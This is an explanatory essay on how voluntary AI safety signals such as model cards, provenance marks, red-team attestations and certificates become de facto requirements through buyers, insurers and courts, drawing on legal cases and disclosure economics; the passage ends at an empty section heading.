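# How voluntary AI safety signals become de facto requirements

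## Voluntary safety signals and the bodies that can demand them

A voluntary safety signal is a document, mark, test result or certificate about an AI system's safety that no law requires the firm to produce. AI developers publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail, mark generated images, describe how testers attacked a system before launch, and pay auditors for certificates. Most of these practices began as suggestions from researchers, industry groups or governments. Some have since become conditions of doing business, because a buyer, insurer, platform or public body that controlled something the firm needed started to ask for them.

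The model card has gone from a voluntary signal to a de facto requirement. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that anyone who releases a machine-learning model should publish a one- or two-page document describing the model's intended uses and measured performance. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and they offered the idea as good practice. Seven years later, Vought (2025) told US federal agencies in a White House budget office memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, that they "must request" model, system or data cards when soliciting offers for a large language model.

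The memorandum binds only agencies, so a developer with no interest in federal customers can still publish nothing. Mitchell and colleagues designed the card to show readers whether a model failed some groups of people more often than others. Vought wanted agencies to use it to check that a model is truthful and ideologically neutral, the two principles of a July 2025 executive order.

### Model cards and system cards

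In 2018, a company that adopted a model trained by someone else usually learned little about its weaknesses. Mitchell and colleagues cited commercial face recognition as an example. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that such systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that the systems, which were already in use, made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

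The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. In the quantitative section, which matters most, the developer reports error rates for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, since an average can hide a failure. In the sample card for a smile detector, "smiling" verdicts were wrong much more often for older men than for any other group. The second sample card covered a toxic-comment classifier whose first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A later version did better, which is why the authors wanted a new card with every release.

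The proposal did not make anyone responsible for checking model cards. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards well enough to prevent misleading ones, and they recommended outside audits and adversarial testing as well. They also let firms withhold proprietary details, including most of what a reader might want to know about training data.

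Developers of large language models later adapted the format into the system card, which covers a deployed product, including the filters and standing instructions around the model. The contents have also changed. Vought says agencies can expect summaries of training, identified risks and mitigations, and benchmark scores, but does not mention the breakdown by group that was the main purpose of the original format.

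### Provenance marks

A provenance mark records how a piece of content was made. It can be a watermark inside the image or sound, or signed data attached to the file. The best-known standard for signed data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded in February 2021. C2PA (2021) gave its purpose as combating disinformation and online content fraud, and mentioned AI only in passing, in a quotation from a Microsoft executive. The coalition took over the technical work of two older projects, one that Adobe led and one that Microsoft and the BBC had built for news. C2PA (2022) published a technical specification in January 2022.

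The C2PA mark, a "Content Credential", works like a tamper-evident seal. When a camera, an editing program or an image generator saves a file, it also writes a record of the tools and processes involved, sometimes with the time and place. The software computes a cryptographic hash of the file and of the record (a short string that changes if anyone alters either) and signs the result. A viewer's software later recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a list of authorities that may issue signing certificates. If the hashes don't match, the file or the record has changed since the signing. The weak point is that metadata can be lost or deliberately removed. C2PA's *FAQs* describe a backup for this case, an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the content that software can use to find the lost record.

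For several years C2PA relied on an interim list of trusted signers. It now runs a conformance program, in which an administering authority vets products and publishes the names of those that pass. C2PA planned to freeze the interim list on January 1, 2026. Anyone may use the specification without a license fee, but only vetted products can obtain certificates under the new trust list, and the certificate authorities set their own prices.

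This vetting applies only to the software that writes the mark. A valid credential shows where a picture came from and whether anyone has altered it since, but a staged or misleading photograph can also carry one. Still, the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, warns that when people use C2PA data to judge trustworthiness, content without it can seem less trustworthy. If so, the mark puts some pressure on publishers who haven't adopted it.

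### Red-team attestations and the White House commitments

In red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon, and record what worked. A red-team attestation is a statement about that testing from the firm or an outside tester. Software companies were familiar with red-teaming long before 2023. In July of that year, the Biden administration obtained voluntary public commitments that included it from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

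The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight parts. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models internally and externally;
2. share information on risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or provenance data for generated audio and images;
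6. publish reports on significant new models;
7. prioritize research on societal risks;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Parts 1, 5 and 6 produce signals that an outsider can ask to see. Under Part 1, testers were to look at biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the control of physical systems, models' capacity to copy themselves, and bias. Under Part 5, the watermark or provenance data had to identify the service or model but not the user, and the companies also promised tools for checking whether an item came from their systems. Part 5 did not cover generated text. The reports under Part 6 were to include the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, though companies could withhold dangerous details.

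At first, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company some way behind the leaders could have signed without ever releasing a model that met this threshold. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the administration changed the threshold for that round to each company's own most advanced model. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

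The White House commitments gave no one the job of checking compliance. PBS reporters noticed this at once, writing in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen signatories on public evidence, with an average of 53%, and call the missing monitoring a design flaw.

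The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues observe that nobody undid the companies' promises.

### Management frameworks, certificates and evaluation badges

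The White House text mentions one existing document as a possible shared standard, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Congress directed NIST to write it, and NIST released it on January 26, 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as "intended for voluntary use".

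The framework divides an organization's work on AI risk into four functions, which Jones Day's *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) summarizes. "Govern" covers the structures, teams and processes that keep attention on risk. "Map" covers identifying risks and what contributes to them, "Measure" covers assessing and monitoring them, and "Manage" covers regularly allocating resources to them. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and is now revising the whole framework. NIST does not certify firms that follow the framework, so a firm's claim to follow it is a self-description.

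A firm that wants outside assurance about how it manages AI can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organization handles AI responsibly. Chatterjee (2023), in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, stressed at publication that the standard is voluntary and certification optional. An auditor looks at the organization and its procedures. ISO (2023) states that the standard takes this approach "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications", so a certificate is weak evidence about any one of a company's models.

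IEC (2025) classes certification as a third-party assessment. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out the competence that certifying bodies need. Until then, for the first nineteen months, certifiers had the general rules for auditing management systems but no published international standard specific to AI. ISO (2025) justifies the new standard by saying that auditors need specialized knowledge of matters such as data quality and transparency.

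*Role of Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, separates requirements, which use the word "shall", from guidelines, which use "should" or "may". Many AI standards offer ways to measure a risk but set no level at which it becomes unacceptable, so someone else has to set that threshold. Leaving it out keeps the standards usable as technology changes, but NTIA concludes that customers and governments cannot assume that a firm which complies has managed its risks acceptably.

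An evaluation badge is more directly about the model itself. Since 2002, NIST has tested the accuracy of private companies' face-recognition algorithms and published the results, including differences by race and gender. In July 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported a new NIST program that grades AI models in selected areas on data exclusive to the program. Developers will find it harder to tune a model to the test if they cannot see the test data in advance.

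### Signals from the firm and signals from outsiders

A firm writes its own model card and decides for itself whether to say that it follows the NIST framework. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a NIST test score comes from an outside body. Red-team attestations can come from either the firm or an outside tester, and the source is worth checking because a developer may summarize an outside tester's findings in its own words. For a Content Credential, the firm's software writes the record, and an outside authority issues the certificate that lets strangers verify the signature.

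A buyer who receives a model card must either trust it or repeat some of the tests. With a certificate, the buyer relies on the assessor, whose judgment is only as reliable as the standard behind it. The accounting firm PwC argued to NTIA that, without a generally accepted body of standards, the word "audit" does not convey how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the findings give. Outside authorship therefore helps, but a vague outside attestation may give a buyer less information than a detailed model card.

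### The gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a body that controls access to something a firm needs. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, examine insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence as ways in which markets already govern AI, and they explain the demand for safety information with a standard formula from finance:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return on an AI investment, σ(X) is the spread of possible outcomes, λ is the decision-maker's dislike of risk, and RAV is the value after adjusting for risk. If a buyer expects a return of 100, with a spread of 60 and a λ of 0.5, the purchase is worth 70 to that buyer. A credible test report that cuts the spread to 20 raises the value to 90, although the product is the same. On this account, a gatekeeper asks for signals out of self-interest, without a regulator having to tell it to.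 But as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, E(X) covers private returns and leaves out harm to third parties unless somebody adds it, so a gatekeeper may have little reason to ask about risks that fall on others.

Five sorts of gatekeeper matter most for AI safety signals.

**Buyers** such as government departments and large companies can make a document a condition of bidding or payment. For example, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a contract clause that allows officials to ask for information on red-teaming.

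**Insurers** can raise a premium, exclude a type of loss or turn an applicant away. Tomei and colleagues cite cyber insurance as the precedent, since cyber insurers charge firms with good security less and sometimes refuse to cover those with poor security.

**Platforms** control whether an app, image or video reaches users and what label it carries. From the start, C2PA's founders promised a standard that would let platforms preserve and read provenance data.

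**Government testers** loosely control pre-release clearance. They may have no legal power to stop a launch, but a developer may hesitate to release a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, before officials have examined it.

**Courts and regulators** control liability. Unlike the others, they usually act after something has gone wrong, when a firm must show that it took reasonable care. A voluntary framework can then become a measure of what the firm ought to have done. Morrison Foerster's *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) notes that this nearly happened with NIST's earlier voluntary cybersecurity framework. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, stated that the framework's core functions corresponded to the "alleged lapses" it had challenged in its enforcement actions.

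## When a voluntary signal counts as a requirement

A de facto requirement is a condition that no law imposes but that a firm cannot refuse without losing access it cannot replace. The access may be to customers, insurance, an app store or anything else the firm needs in order to sell. The best evidence of whether a signal has become a requirement is what happens to a firm that goes without it. The number of firms that have the signal is weaker evidence, and so is the fact that it is labelled "voluntary".

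### The cost of refusal

Suppose a software vendor has $10 million in yearly sales and a 40% margin, so it keeps 40 cents of each dollar after the costs of serving customers. Customers who account for 30% of sales start demanding a certificate that costs $500,000. If the vendor refuses and they leave, it loses $3 million in sales and $1.2 million in margin, so buying the certificate would leave it $700,000 better off.

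More generally, refusal costs more than compliance when

s × m × R > C

Here s is the share of sales that depends on the signal, m is the margin, R is total sales and C is the cost of the signal. This vendor breaks even when s is 12.5%, because 12.5% of its $4 million margin is $500,000, the cost of the certificate. If customers with only 5% of sales want the certificate, refusing loses $200,000 in margin, so the vendor is $300,000 better off without it. At 15%, refusing loses $600,000, so the vendor is $100,000 better off buying it.

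That alone doesn't make it a requirement, since firms buy many things that pay for themselves. Suppose the vendor also has $3 million in fixed costs, so it normally earns a profit of $1 million. At a 15% share, it earns $400,000 if it refuses and $500,000 if it complies, so refusing is worse but the vendor survives. At 25%, refusal wipes out the profit, and at 30% it produces a loss of $200,000. No sharp line separates a sensible purchase from a requirement, but the purchase becomes more like a requirement as refusal comes closer to driving the firm out of the market.

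The calculation also assumes that the vendor doesn't replace the customers who leave. If it could win back 60% of the lost business elsewhere at the same margin, refusal at the 30% share would cost $480,000, slightly less than the certificate. A certificate that stays valid for three years without further fees costs about $167,000 a year, which lowers the break-even share to a little over 4%. The formula also doesn't show when a vendor is priced out of the market. A vendor a tenth of the size would lose less by refusing than by paying, but only because it couldn't afford the certificate, and it would still lose the customers who require one.

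### Mandates, habits, advantages and threats

A firm that ignores a legal mandate breaks the law and faces a penalty, even if its customers don't care. The same document can be a legal mandate for the gatekeeper and a de facto requirement for the supplier. Model cards can have this dual status under the 2025 White House memorandum, which binds agencies but not developers.

If every developer publishes a model card because its engineers think it good practice, and a developer could stop without losing anything, the card is a habit rather than a requirement. A signal is a competitive advantage if it brings in extra business but firms without it keep the business they had. For example, a certificate is an advantage when it wins a vendor two new hospital clients. If the vendor's existing hospital clients then refuse to renew without the certificate, it is becoming a requirement.

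An official's threat is hard to distinguish from a buyer's demand, because refusing either can hurt a firm just as much. A buyer who insists on a certificate withholds only their own money. An official who hints that an uncooperative firm will face an investigation, perhaps over an unrelated matter, is using the power of the state. Both can create a de facto requirement, but the official may have no right to apply the pressure.

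### A seal from the gas industry

Judges have decided similar questions under competition, trade and free-speech law. The clearest case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Radiant Burners, Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961). Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, a trade body, tested burners in its own laboratories and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice but did not get the seal. It sued the association and ten of its members, alleging that the tests followed no objective standard and that some of its competitors influenced them. It also alleged that gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal.

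A customer who cannot get gas has no use for a gas burner, so in the terms of the vendor example, s was 100%, and Radiant had no way to replace the lost sales. Radiant had wanted the seal but failed to get it. The cost of refusal is therefore the cost of not having the signal, whether a firm declines it or fails to obtain it.

The lower courts dismissed the suit. The appeals court reasoned that the public had suffered no harm, since the complaint showed no appreciable drop in overall sales of gas burners. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that a conspiracy to withhold gas from unapproved burners was itself a restraint that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids. Radiant could not sell its burners, "whatever may be their virtues". The Court was deciding only whether the suit could proceed, so it took the unproven allegations as true. It objected to the joint refusal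 to supply gas. A trade body that tests burners and publishes the results, without any such agreement, would present a different case.

### A certificate for copper fittings

In *Fra.bo v. DVGW* (2012), the EU Court of Justice considered a product certificate that buyers were legally free to ignore but almost never did. DVGW, a private non-profit association, wrote technical standards for the German water industry and certified products against them. Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for joining pipes. According to *The New Approach to the New Approach* (Schepel, 2013), DVGW amended its standard to require fittings to withstand 3,000 hours in boiling water. Fra.bo did not supply test results that satisfied DVGW, and DVGW cancelled its certificate in June 2005, according to the FIREU Newsletter, a German legal bulletin. DVGW had also rejected a report from an Italian testing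 firm because DVGW had not approved that firm as a laboratory.

German law allowed fittings to be sold without the certificate in two ways. It presumed that certified products met the "acknowledged rules of technology", but a manufacturer could hire an independent expert to show the same thing. Water suppliers and their customers could also agree to depart from the rules, which were only general conditions of sale. European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) reports that the Court found the expert route "of little or no practical use" because of the extra cost and administrative difficulty. The freedom to agree on other terms also made little difference, since almost all German consumers bought certified fittings. The Court concluded that DVGW "in reality holds the power to regulate the entry into the German market", and that the EU's rules on the free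 movement of goods therefore applied to it.

Immediately after the ruling, European Law Blog asked whether the result would have been different if some percentage of German consumers had ignored the certificate, or if the expert route had been easier. The same two quantities, the share of sales at stake and the chance of replacing them, decide the vendor's case. The Court gave no threshold for either.

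Schepel reads the ruling more narrowly. In a 2008 case against Belgium, the same Court had held that a member state breaks the free-movement rules even by "encouraging" firms to obtain national marks of conformity. On this reading, the fault in *Fra.bo* lay with the German regulation that favored certified products, and the Court held only that the state could not escape the rules on the ground that a private body did the certifying. The length of the test, which required boiling the fittings for 3,000 hours, would make no difference.

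The Court's answer partly supports Schepel, because it covers certification only where national legislation treats the certified products as compliant. A certificate that buyers demand but the law does not back might fall outside the ruling, however much a firm lost by going without it. The refusal-cost test does not require legal backing. Plaia notes that the appeal court in Düsseldorf applied the ruling in August 2013.

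Schepel saw the same arrangement across EU product law. Manufacturers may prove in any way they like that a product meets the essential safety requirements, but if they follow the official European standard, the product is presumed to meet them. Proving compliance any other way is so expensive and complicated that the standard is voluntary in form only.

### The dolphin-safe label

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules distinguish technical regulations, which are mandatory, from standards, which are voluntary (Jean Monnet Program teaching materials, 2025). In *US-Tuna II*, Mexico and the United States disagreed about whether the US rules for labeling tuna "dolphin-safe" were a technical regulation or a standard. The rules denied the label to all tuna caught by "setting on" dolphins, a method in which crews encircle dolphins with a net to catch the tuna swimming below them.

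*Tuna–Dolphin II* (Crowley and Howse, 2014) describes the US measure as monitoring and enforcing a private voluntary label. The WTO panel that first heard the case nevertheless ruled, by a majority, that compliance was mandatory. One panelist dissented, which is rare in WTO disputes, and classified the scheme as a voluntary standard because sellers could still lawfully sell tuna without the label.

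The Appellate Body sided with the majority in the World Trade Organization's *Measures concerning the importation, marketing and sale of tuna and tuna products* (2012). It reasoned that US law imposed a single, binding set of conditions on any statement about the dolphin safety of tuna. A seller who protected dolphins by another method could not describe the product as dolphin-safe, even in different words or under a rival label. The measure was therefore not voluntary, even though sellers could still sell tuna without mentioning dolphins.

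Suppose a law let anyone sell an AI model but allowed the words "safety-tested" only for models that had passed one particular test. Compliance with that law would be mandatory under the Appellate Body's reasoning but voluntary under the dissenter's. Under the refusal-cost test, the answer would depend on how many customers a seller would lose by making no safety claim.

The dissent's test is more certain, because a lawyer can apply it by reading the statute. But legal permission to sell a product is of little use if nobody will buy it, as the court found in Fra.bo. The Appellate Body identified that the law had closed off every substitute for the official claim, which matters for whether a signal can be replaced. Its ruling did not depend on how much trade a seller without the label would lose. Third World Network reports that in later rounds of the dispute, both countries accepted that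 the revised US measure was a technical regulation and that it put Mexican tuna at a disadvantage in the US market.

### Persuasion and coercion by officials

When the pressure comes from a public official, American courts ask whether the official was persuading or coercing. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers, was investigating insurance programs that the NRA, the gun-rights group, offered its members. The NRA alleged in its complaint that Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and raised a range of technical violations unrelated to the NRA. It alleged that she said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and that Lloyd's agreed to scale back that business.

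Two months later Vullo sent insurers and banks letters that "encouraged" them to review their ties with the NRA. An appeals court found the letters even-handed in tone and not coercive. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the appeals court had not considered the letters together with the meeting and Vullo's power to investigate and fine the recipients. It held that an official crosses the line when a reasonable person could understand the conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. Lower courts look at the official's tone and authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and any mention of adverse consequences, but the justices endorsed these factors only as "helpful guideposts."

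The ruling also drew on how the companies reacted. Minutes of a later Lloyd's board meeting recorded that the investigation had turned the gun issue into a regulatory and legal matter. The Court relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 case about a state commission that sent a book distributor lists of objectionable titles. The commission could not impose penalties, but it could recommend prosecution, and police officers followed up on its notices. The Court held in that case that the distributor's compliance "was not voluntary".

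*Vullo* does not forbid officials from pressing a developer for a safety report. Justice Jackson wrote separately to stress that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since governments coerce people whenever they enforce the law. A plaintiff must also show that the coercion violated someone's speech rights. The ruling did not settle the case in the NRA's favor, because the justices assumed its allegations were true and left open whether Vullo had immunity. An appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

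The case is more useful here as a guide to when agreement with a government request is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials can also coerce by threatening future regulation, and that some scholars call such informal pressure "jawboning". The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments knew that legislation might follow, but a government's public statement that it intends to regulate an industry is very different from a private offer to drop unrelated charges. Closer cases are likely where an agency asks for something specific and holds power over the firm in other matters, as can happen with pre-release testing of frontier models.

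### Where the rulings agree and conflict

In *Radiant Burners*, *Fra.bo* and *Vullo*, the judges considered what a party would lose by refusing to comply, even though it was formally free to refuse. In each case, somebody controlled something the other party could not easily get elsewhere: gas, German customers, or a regulator's goodwill. Behavior served as evidence in all three cases: utilities allegedly refused to supply gas, consumers bought certified fittings, and insurers cut their ties. For an AI safety signal, comparable evidence would be lost contracts, rejected insurance applications, or firms that first declined to produce the signal and then gave in.

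The rulings conflict over whether the state has to be involved. Radiant could sue over a purely private arrangement. The EU Court relied at least in part on a German regulation, and the Appellate Body was judging a government measure. *Vullo* concerns only officials, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private buyers. The definition of a de facto requirement used here follows *Radiant Burners* in not requiring state involvement, because a firm that loses its customers to private pressure is no better off than one that loses them to state pressure.

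The two courts in *Radiant Burners* also differed over whose loss counts. The appeals court looked at the whole market and saw burners selling as before, while the U.S. Supreme Court looked at the one company that could not sell. A de facto requirement likewise has to be judged firm by firm, because a company that supplies hospitals may need a certificate that is irrelevant to one that sells games.

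Some of the disagreement comes from the different laws involved. The judges were deciding whether someone had acted unlawfully, but a de facto requirement can be lawful. None of these four rulings stops a hospital from choosing to require a certificate for every AI product it buys.

### Two badges

Suppose that all of the vendor's rivals display a safety badge that costs $500,000, and no buyer has ever asked about it. If buyers really don't care, the badge is only a habit, s is zero, and the vendor saves the whole fee by going without. But buyers may not ask because every supplier already has one. If the vendor then let its badge lapse and lost customers who account for 30% of its sales, the badge would have been a requirement all along, unnoticed because nobody had tried to sell without it. Adoption figures would be the same in both cases, so one needs to find a firm that lacks the badge,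 such as a new entrant, and see whether it can sell.

Suppose that hardly any rivals have the badge and only one large buyer asks for it. If that buyer accounts for 30% of the vendor's sales, refusing costs the vendor $1.2 million, the same as when many customers asked for it. The badge is then a requirement for this vendor, even though it is rare in the market. If the buyer accounts for 10%, refusing costs $400,000, and the vendor can afford to lose the contract. A competitor that doesn't sell to this buyer, and doesn't plan to, can ignore the badge.

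A single buyer can also bargain, which many small customers cannot easily do. Until a supplier has the badge, a buyer who insists on it has nobody to buy from and may have to pay for the certification or drop the condition. Once one supplier obtains the badge, its rivals lose that leverage.

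## Why some signals harden and others fade

A rival's safety badge can hurt a vendor even when no buyer has asked for one, because buyers may wonder why the vendor has nothing to show. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out how far this suspicion can push sellers to disclose. Economists call this unraveling, and it is the best understood of four mechanisms that can turn a voluntary signal into a de facto requirement. The other three are buyers relying on tests that someone else has run, officials and managers wanting documents that protect them from blame, and terms being copied from one contract to another.

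### Silence as bad news

Suppose five vendors sell similar AI systems with safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and buyers would pay an amount equal to the score if they knew it. Each vendor knows its own score and can prove it. Buyers cannot see the scores, so they value any vendor that doesn't disclose its score at the average for all such vendors.

If buyers would value five vendors at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 under full disclosure, they value each at the average of 50 when nobody discloses. The vendor at 90 gains by disclosing, which lowers the average of the silent vendors to 40. The vendor at 70 then discloses, and the average falls to 30. The vendor at 50 had nothing to gain at the start but now gains 20, so it discloses too. The average falls to 20, so the vendor at 30 also discloses. Only the vendor at 10 stays silent, and buyers can infer its low value from its silence.

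In this example, the middle vendor at first stood to lose nothing by staying silent. Disclosures by two competitors raised that potential loss to 20, even though no buyer had demanded anything.

If disclosure costs 15, the process stops earlier.

| Vendors still silent | Value of staying silent | Best silent vendor's value after disclosing and paying 15 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 75 | Discloses |
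| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | 55 | Discloses |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 35 | Discloses |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 15 | Stays silent |

At a cost of 25 only the top two vendors disclose, and above 40 nobody does. In general, a cost keeps vendors below some threshold silent, a result that *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure remains possible unless the cost leaves some firms worse off than if buyers assumed the worst about them. If buyers in the example take every silent vendor for a 10, the vendor at 30 nets 15 after a disclosure cost of 15, so it discloses. It would stay silent only if the cost were above 20. The same cost of 15 can therefore produce three disclosures or four, depending on what buyers believed beforehand.

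The argument also requires that vendors can prove their claims. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the Grossman–Milgrom result depends on a sender who "can prove any true claim". A self-written model card falls well short of that standard, and an outside test comes closer. Buyers must also know that the vendor has something to disclose. If a small developer may never have tested its model for bias, buyers can't treat its silence as an admission of bad results.

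Finally, buyers need a way to reward small differences. In *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), buyers have only a few options, and firms can often withhold some information. Suppose a hospital can only approve or reject each vendor, and approves those with an expected quality of at least 40. If all five vendors stay silent, the hospital expects the average quality of 50 from each and approves them all, including the vendor at 10. The vendor at 90 would gain nothing by publishing its score, because the hospital would approve it anyway.

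### People who do not suspect silence

Experiments have cast doubt on the assumption that buyers think this way. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders guessed fairly accurately how receivers would act, and those who expected to get away with silence withheld more.

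In the five-vendor example, suppose disclosure is free, but half the buyers always value a silent vendor at 50 while the other half reason correctly, and a vendor earns the average of the two valuations. The vendors at 90, 70 and 50 still disclose. The vendor at 30 stays silent because it can earn 35 that way, with the trusting half paying 50 and the suspicious half paying 20. Disclosure therefore stops at the same point as it did when disclosing cost 15.

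An article on disclosure at the economics site VoxEU recommends that policymakers "help customers to understand the sound of silence". For AI safety signals, feedback probably matters more. An insurer that handles hundreds of claims can learn what a missing test report tends to mean, but a clinic that buys one diagnostic tool every few years cannot. If so, unraveling should work best where professional gatekeepers buy or underwrite, and badly in consumer markets.

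### Borrowed tests

A buyer may also want a signal without suspecting anyone. According to Tomei and colleagues, large companies are unsure how to measure or control the risks of using AI in their operations, and this uncertainty is a major barrier to adoption. Some AI suppliers have resorted to unlimited indemnities, promises to cover whatever the customer loses, to keep up sales.

An outside test may be cheaper if many buyers can share it. Suppose forty hospitals would each have to spend $50,000 to test a diagnostic tool, or $2 million in total. One assessor could test the tool for $500,000 and give all forty the result. FedRAMP, the US government's shared security review for cloud services, is based on the same idea. Once a competitor has such a result, each hospital that buys from a vendor without one has to spend $50,000 on testing that it could have avoided by buying from the competitor.

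For this to work, buyers must trust the assessor, and the test must cover how they plan to use the product. A children's hospital learns little from a trial on adult patients. Indemnities weaken the mechanism because a buyer who can count on compensation has less need to know the risk. Indemnities don't help a patient harmed by the tool unless the hospital's own losses include the patient's.

### Protection from blame

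A purchasing manager may want a certificate even if it reveals nothing about the product. Suppose an AI tool has a 2% chance of failing badly, certified or not. A failure would do $100,000 of damage to the manager's career without a certificate on file, but only $20,000 with one, because the manager could point to an assessor who approved the tool. Somebody else pays for the certificate, and it is worth $1,600 to the manager, which is 2% of the $80,000 difference.

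A manager may require a safety document as protection against blame, but only if the manager expects to be blamed, superiors or auditors accept the document as an excuse, and someone else bears the cost. Nobody has to read the document for this to work. This explanation is inferred from incentives, and direct evidence would be hard to collect because few managers will admit to the motive. Finding organizations that demand reports and never open them would suggest this motive, although inertia could explain the same behavior.

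### Clauses that spread by copying

Lawyers seldom write purchase contracts from scratch, so once someone adds a model-card clause to a company's template, later contracts include it by default, even for products that nobody would have worried about. Security questionnaires grow in the same way. A flow-down clause requires a supplier to impose the buyer's conditions on its own suppliers, so the requirement reaches firms that have never dealt with the buyer. If a buyer has 50 suppliers and each has 20 of its own, one clause could reach 1,000 more firms.

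Someone has to decide to remove the clause. Whoever deletes a safety condition may have to answer for it after an accident, and nobody gets much credit for a shorter questionnaire. Such terms are therefore likely to accumulate, provided that many people reuse the same documents and suppliers find it easier to sign than to argue. But copying cannot start a requirement, because somebody must first want the document for one of the other reasons.

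The explanations based on copying and blame protection rest mainly on reasoning about how organizations behave. Either can easily explain any requirement after the fact, so both need testing against signals that did not become requirements.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

The 2023 White House commitments offer such a test, because the promises were written down in advance and no gatekeeper enforced them. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in the original wording, using a method inspired by an index of developers' transparency. They scored all sixteen signatories on what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024. Two of the authors separately judged each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

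OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. A zero on an indicator means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, so a company could have kept the promise in private. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

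The differences between promises are more informative than the ranking of companies. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. All but Apple reported uses for which their models were unsuitable. But eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and none got full marks. The average score for that promise was 17% according to the paper's abstract and 22.9% according to its results section. Only the lower figure is possible, because with three indicators, eleven zeros and no perfect score, the average cannot exceed 21%.

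Rewards for outsiders who report flaws scored little better, at 34%, and eight companies got zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Provenance had the highest average, 92%, but companies that made no image or audio models got the points automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

These results fit the disclosure argument fairly well. A report on capabilities costs little, interests almost every customer and also serves as advertising. Protecting model weights well is expensive and hard for outsiders to verify. Much of the benefit goes to people whom a stolen model might harm, so customers have little reason to ask about it. Secrecy also explains part of the gap, since a detailed account of a company's defenses could help an attacker.

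The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behavior. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better.

### Policies that their authors can rewrite

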